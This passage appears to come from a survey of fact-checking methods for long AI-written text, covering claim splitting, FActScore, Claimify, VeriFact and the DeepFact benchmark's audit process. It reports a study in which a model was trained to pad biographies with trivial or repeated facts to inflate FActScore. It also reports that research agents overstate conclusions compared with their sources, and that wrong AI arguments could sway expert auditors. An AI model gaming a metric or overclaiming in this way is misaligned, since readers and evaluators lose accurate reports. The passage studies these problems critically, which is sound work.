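Studies of numerical claims also conflict on whether splitting claims helps. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting raised F1 by 31.6%, despite some errors from splitting too much or too little. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), breaking a claim into yes-or-no questions lowered performance, mainly because some questions about side issues misled the model. The models also made several attempts at each claim, which already covered different aspects of it, so splitting had less to add.

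The best claim size also depends on the model that judges the claim. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, merged single facts from biographies into claims containing 2, 4, 8 or 16 facts. They also split some facts into fragments, such as "String exists" from a sentence about a poetry collection called *The String*. Each model was most confident at a different claim size. One Llama model did best with two facts per claim, although FActScore's prompt is meant to produce claims with one.

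Lu and colleagues then trained a small program to decide, step by step, whether to split a claim in two. It received a reward when splitting made the judging model more confident, which in their tests usually meant more accurate. The program raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over fixed splitting prompts. The judging models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The large claims were made by joining single facts, so the test could not fully measure what splitting loses when a sentence links its facts by cause or condition.

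### Scores that trivial claims can raise

When the score is the share of true claims, it depends on how large the claims are and which ones are chosen. A biography with 5 true claims out of 10 scores 50%. If the model adds ten versions of "She was a person", 15 of the 20 claims are true and the score rises to 75%.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a Mistral model to write biographies full of obvious facts, and separately trained it to repeat itself. They scored the biographies with FActScore, with and without the CORE filter. The filter keeps a set of claims in which none implies another, favoring claims that are hard to guess and dropping those that would be true of almost anyone.

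| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54% | 50% |
| Obvious facts | 83% | 36% |
| Repeated facts | 78% | 22% |

Ordinary text seems to contain much less padding. In *DnDScore* (2024), the same kind of filtering changed FActScore by at most about 2% in most setups and by almost 4% in one. The filter therefore matters most when developers train a model to score well.

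### Repairing the claims

Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, is meant to prevent bad claims. A model first removes opinions and other content that nobody can check. It then looks for ambiguous wording, as in "They will update the policy next year", and uses the surrounding text to settle the meaning. If readers would probably still disagree about the meaning, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear claims in it. Otherwise, the model splits the sentence and adds missing context in brackets so readers can see what it inferred.

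Claimify covered 88% of the checkable details, about the same as SAFE. Its main advantage was leaving out 89% of the uncheckable ones, compared with 26% for SAFE. This would reduce false alarms on opinions but would not help a checker find more errors.

Metropolitansky and Larson also tested whether missing context affects the verdict. They had a model write a fuller version of each claim, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. When they searched with Google, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 12.5% of SAFE's. Some verdicts may have differed because the two searches found different pages, but Claimify clearly did not solve the problem of missing context.

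VeriFact, by Liu and colleagues, repairs the claims that SAFE's splitter produces. Three models look for incomplete claims and for missing links of time or cause, and a model then rewrites the claims or adds new ones. On answers chosen for having many such problems, GPT-4o judged 57% of SAFE's claims incomplete, compared with 23% of VeriFact's. The number of missing links per answer fell from 1.22 to 0.76.

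GPT-4o was also one of the three models that looked for problems, so it was partly evaluating its own output. A version of VeriFact without GPT-4o did nearly as well, with 26% of its claims incomplete. These figures measure the quality of the claims, not how many errors a complete checker would catch. The repairs take several extra model calls, which makes VeriFact slow and expensive to run on large amounts of text.

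### When splitting is worth the loss

Checking a sentence whole is also risky, because evidence for one part can make the rest look supported. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a three-part medical claim whose verdict depended on the direction of a change in certain neurons. The checker reached the right verdict only after judging that part separately. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also reports that a checker accepted complex statements on partial evidence when the splitter left them whole.

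Splitting a claim also makes evidence easier to find. *Factcheck-Bench* gives the example of a claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX. If a page only calls him the CEO, a checker that has split the claim can accept that part and search for evidence on the other two. If one of those turns out to be false, the checker can show an editor which words to change, which a single score for a whole passage can't do.

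These advantages outweigh the losses for biographies, encyclopedia entries, product descriptions and other texts that mostly list separate facts. Such texts seldom depend on a chain of causes, and the evidence for them is often spread over several pages. The losses matter more for stories, accident reports, case histories, explanations of why something happened, and advice that holds only under certain conditions. A checker should keep each condition in these texts with its claim and also read the passage as a whole.

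ElementCheck compromises by splitting only complicated sentences, but it would not notice two correct sentences in the wrong order. When the source document is available, a second model call can compare the order of events in the document and the summary. A checker that relies on web searches has a harder task because it must first find out when each event happened. In Lena's case, it would need to find the dates when the company fired her and when she gave the documents to the newspaper, since the summary contains neither.

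## DeepFact: checking research reports that experts struggle to verify

AI research agents search the web, read dozens of pages and write long reports with citations. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and according to *DeepFact*, a difficult claim can take hours to check. A reader can check when a bridge opened with one reliable page. But one report in the study called a scheduling method "the most promising approach" for changeable construction projects, and a reader can't check that claim without knowing the research on the rival methods too.

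Comparing each sentence with the page it cites catches some errors, and *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2026) puts the citation accuracy of systems that write research reports at 40% to 80%. But many sentences draw on several papers and cite none of them. A cited page can also be out of date. For example, a 2011 study found that ADHD medication did not raise adults' risk of serious cardiovascular events, but newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

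Reports also draw stronger conclusions than their sources support. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) gives the example of a report that favored one way of generating images over another. One cited paper found that its model beat a rival in human ratings, but a table in the same paper showed the rival ahead on another test. A checker that looks for one supporting passage would stop at the human ratings and miss the table.

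Singha Roy and colleagues had one agent search the cited documents for evidence supporting a report's conclusions and another search for limits and counterevidence. A model then scored how far each conclusion overstated the combined evidence. Depending on the test set, the model rated 25% to 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol as materially overstated, 45% to 54% from Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

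### Known answers hidden among real claims

DeepFact tested whether specialists could label such reports reliably. It recruited PhD students who had published in the fields they would check, such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions, received reports on them from three research agents, and chose the three reports they felt most able to check. The test set has 15 reports, so five students seem to have taken part.

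The developers picked about 40 sentences per report, favoring important ones and those an AI checker had flagged as doubtful. The experts decided whether published research supported each sentence, contradicted it or was inconclusive. The last two answers both count as "unsupported" in the scores.

Among the 621 test sentences, the developers hid 143 with known answers. They made the unsupported ones by planting errors in real sentences:

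- They swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance genes in soil.
- They changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300.
- They turned persistence from one of several influences on language learners' listening scores into the "primary factor".

This takes little expertise, because the developers only have to confirm that they introduced an error. For the supported claims, they chose narrow statements with an explicit citation. A model and then a person confirmed that the citation supported each statement.

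Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). The developers had planned four unsupported claims for each supported one, but the test set has just over five, with 120 unsupported and 23 supported. Marking every claim as unsupported would therefore have scored 84%.

The 60.8% therefore mostly reflects how many planted errors the experts missed. They made 56 mistakes, of which at most 23 could have been false alarms, so they missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors. This means they caught between 53% and 73% of them. Their accuracy would probably have been higher on an ordinary report, where most sentences are supported. If 27% of the claims in a text were unsupported, and the experts accepted every supported claim and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, they would score about 87%.

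Limited time may explain some of the misses. The whole project took over 400 expert-hours, about two-thirds of them in this first round. Even if all those hours went into the test set, that is only about 25 minutes per sentence. Adding more experts would not easily fix this. In a pilot, second annotators from slightly different specialties often deferred to the first, so agreement rose but accuracy did not necessarily improve.

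### Auditing disputes

The developers' alternative, called audit-then-score, treats the labels as provisional.

1. A checker, the "challenger", judges every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor, who may be a person or another AI agent, compares this case with the reasons for the current label and keeps the better-supported verdict.
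4. The accepted changes form a new version of the benchmark, and the challenger receives its score on that version.

In the study, the experts audited three increasingly strong challengers. The "four rounds" include the first one, in which they worked alone.

| Round | Challenger | Hidden claims judged correctly (of 143) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 87 (60.8%) |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 115 (80.4%) |
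| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 123 (86.0%) |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 130 (90.9%) |

*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article about the project, attributes the improvement to the change of task. An expert starting from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, whereas an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases.

The published breakdown of changed verdicts matches the first audit round. The experts had been wrong on 56 hidden claims. The agent was right on 40 of these, and the experts accepted its correction on 32. On another 23 claims, the experts had been right and the agent was wrong, and it led them to change their correct verdict on 4.

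The label and the challenger had both been wrong on the remaining 16, and the experts corrected none of those. An audit starts when the two disagree, so it has little chance of finding an error they share.

Some of the improvement could have come from checking the claims a second time, since no group did so without an agent's help. The 16 uncorrected claims suggest that rechecking alone achieved little, although the experts may have had no reason to revisit claims that nobody disputed.

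The experts' score could also have risen because they grew more suspicious, since most of the hidden claims were unsupported. Suspicion can't explain the whole rise, because they scored 90.9% in the last round and flagging every claim would have scored 84%. They made 13 mistakes in that round, so they caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors. But if all 13 were false alarms, they wrongly flagged more than half of the 23 supported claims.

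### How DeepFact-Eval works

DeepFact-Eval, the developers' own checker, judges one sentence at a time.

1. It reads the whole report to work out what the sentence means in context.
2. It writes up to five varied search queries, to cover as much of the relevant research as possible.
3. It retrieves documents through Google, and a cheaper model summarizes them.
4. It asks each document detailed questions about points that the summary may have left out.
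5. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more. Then it gives a verdict with reasons.

SAFE, by contrast, judges small facts from search snippets. The next table compares the checkers on the benchmark's final labels. All of them used GPT-4.1 except in the last row. The middle columns come from the published precision and recall, which imply that about 61% of the sentences were supported.

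| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported sentences flagged | Supported sentences passed | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 77% | 37% | – |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 61% | 51% | – |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 80% | 41% | – |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 59% | 58% | – |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 22% | 99% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 76.3% | 56% | 89% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 77% | 88% | $1.16 |
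| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 92% | – |

DeepFact-Eval beat SAFE by 27.5 points because it flagged fewer supported sentences. SAFE flagged 59% of the supported sentences, though it also caught slightly more of the unsupported ones than DeepFact-Eval did. Snippets seldom contain enough to confirm a technical claim, and SAFE flags claims when it can't find support. The comparison also disadvantages SAFE because a sentence fails if any one of its small facts does. Marking every sentence as supported would have scored about 61%, more than any of the first four checkers.

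GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the developers adapted for checking, made the opposite mistake. It accepted pages on roughly the right topic as support and missed more than three-quarters of the unsupported sentences. Letting it search more did not help.

SmolAgents, the challenger in the first audit round, reached 68.8% at $0.62 per sentence. The table omits it because its published precision and recall do not fit the same share of supported sentences. It was also at a disadvantage because the developers had chosen sentences for the test using the ones it flagged as doubtful, so any false alarms it had raised were more likely to be included.

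DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per sentence, so checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350. Checking related sentences in groups of ten reduces this to about $63. Accuracy drops only slightly, but the share of unsupported sentences it catches falls from 77% to 56%.

Reading more documents does not prevent every mistake. In one case, DeepFact-Eval accepted a claim that researchers had proposed training special models to evaluate long texts. It relied on the cited paper, which described an earlier study this way, but that study had used existing models as judges.

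### Results on older datasets

The developers also tried DeepFact-Eval on three older datasets and reviewed its disagreements with the labels. On SciFact, a set of claims based on scientific papers, it matched 159 of 188 labels (84.6%). In 12 of the 29 disagreements, the evidence supplied with the label did not support the label. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer" was labeled correct, but in the study behind that label, the finding of no convincing link applied only to common variants of the gene.

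In the other 17 disputes, experts sided with the label in 6 and with DeepFact-Eval in 4, and could not settle 7. From this the developers estimate a true accuracy of 94.7%. This estimate is generous because it counts DeepFact-Eval as correct in all 12 cases with poor evidence, although a label can be right even if its evidence is poor.

DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from the expert labels on 90 of 200 sentences from ExpertQA. Experts rechecked 30 of the disputed sentences without seeing either verdict and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. This is strong evidence against the original labels, though the experts were allowed to use AI tools that may make the same mistakes as DeepFact-Eval.

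For *Factcheck-Bench*, the developers reviewed the disputes themselves and raised the estimated accuracy from 82% to 93%. According to their appendix, the labels were wrong in 32 of the 36 disputes, which would put the accuracy at 98%, not 93%. In one dispute, they rejected a label of "false" for the claim that computing with an abacus does not need large amounts of energy.

Like the review of SAFE's disagreements with human raters, these reviews covered only disputes, so they could raise DeepFact-Eval's score but never lower it.

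### Whether a persuasive mistake could enter the benchmark

If arguments from checkers can change the labels, a convincing but wrong argument can too. DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in the last two audit rounds, so it had a chance to move the labels toward its own verdicts. The developers did not audit objections from SAFE, VeriScore, FIRE, Factcheck-GPT or GPT-Researcher, because none of these checkers had beaten DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. If one of them judged a wrongly labeled sentence correctly, it still lost a point.

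This bias is unlikely to explain DeepFact-Eval's whole lead. Correcting a label that wrongly favored DeepFact-Eval would lower its number of correct answers by one and raise a rival's by at most one. At least 45 of the 478 ordinary test labels, or 9%, would therefore have to be wrong in its favor to erase its lead over GPT-Researcher. In the first audit round, the agent led the experts to abandon a correct answer on about 3% of the hidden claims. A stronger agent might do so more often, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact score of 83.4%.

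One of the paper's examples relies on an argument that looks stronger than it is. A report stated that in 2024 a trial called PILLAR had found that 75% of US participants preferred an injected HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The benchmark labels this claim "contradicted" because the trial was due to end in December 2025 and the cited press release does not mention it. But a trial can publish results before it ends, and a bad citation does not make a claim false. The evidence given justifies "inconclusive" at most. The error does not affect the checkers' scores, because both labels count as unsupported, but it would mislead a reader who relied on the explanation.

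Experiments on AI-assisted fact-checking suggest that the way an argument is presented affects how accurately people judge claims. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers judge sentences from Google's Gemini with different kinds of help. On the sentences where the AI assistant was least confident, showing only its search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the assistant's verdict was right, and did not lower accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy more when the verdict was right, but made the workers significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

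DeepFact's auditors see the challenger's verdict and reasoning, the kind of help that misled these workers. But they also see the case for the existing label, and when Jain and colleagues showed workers two opposing arguments, the arguments neither misled them nor made them more accurate. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that explanations built around quoted evidence did not make people rely too much on wrong advice, but warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. Neither study tested specialists, who may be harder to mislead in their own fields.

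DeepFact has safeguards. The experts did not know how good each agent was, and the developers told them that the agents made errors and that the experts' own earlier labels contained some too. Each label comes with reasons that others can challenge, and the developers plan to publish every version with a list of changes. In future rounds, AI agents will do most of the auditing, and experts will audit the labels again once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. The hidden claims are meant to reveal any decline in quality.

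The hidden claims are the weakest of these safeguards. They contain planted errors of kinds that the developers expected, so they barely test how auditors handle questions on which the research itself conflicts. They are also a poor way to detect auditors who have become too suspicious. If the auditors rejected 5 more of the 23 supported claims, accuracy would fall by only 3.5 points, and catching 5 more planted errors would cancel the drop.

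About a month after the audits, the experts labeled the ordinary claims again and agreed with their earlier decisions 92.7% of the time. This shows their verdicts were stable, but they were looking at the same agents' arguments, so they could have accepted the same mistakes twice. New experts who saw only the evidence would be a better test. They should also recheck a random sample of undisputed claims, where shared errors would otherwise remain.

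### Errors in other answer keys

Physicists have run into the same problem with calculations. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists supplied 50 unpublished research problems with answers. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several wrong. When the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and each corrected answer matched Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

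These corrections are more convincing than a disputed judgment about the literature. The answers were mostly numbers that are hard to guess, so a specialist who recalculates and gets Astra's number is unlikely to have done so by chance. The specialists were also admitting their own mistakes. But some of them had used AI tools to solve the problems, so their solutions and Astra's answers may occasionally share an error.

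*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found similar faults in six published physics benchmarks. In three of them, which draw on public exercises and exams, physicists examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They attributed only 4 of these failures to the model. The others came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or mistakes by automatic graders. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

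Disagreement with a label is still only a reason to recheck it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer, which differed from the label. Only 23.8% of the labels checked were wrong. Adopting the models' majority answer in such cases would have introduced far more errors than it removed.
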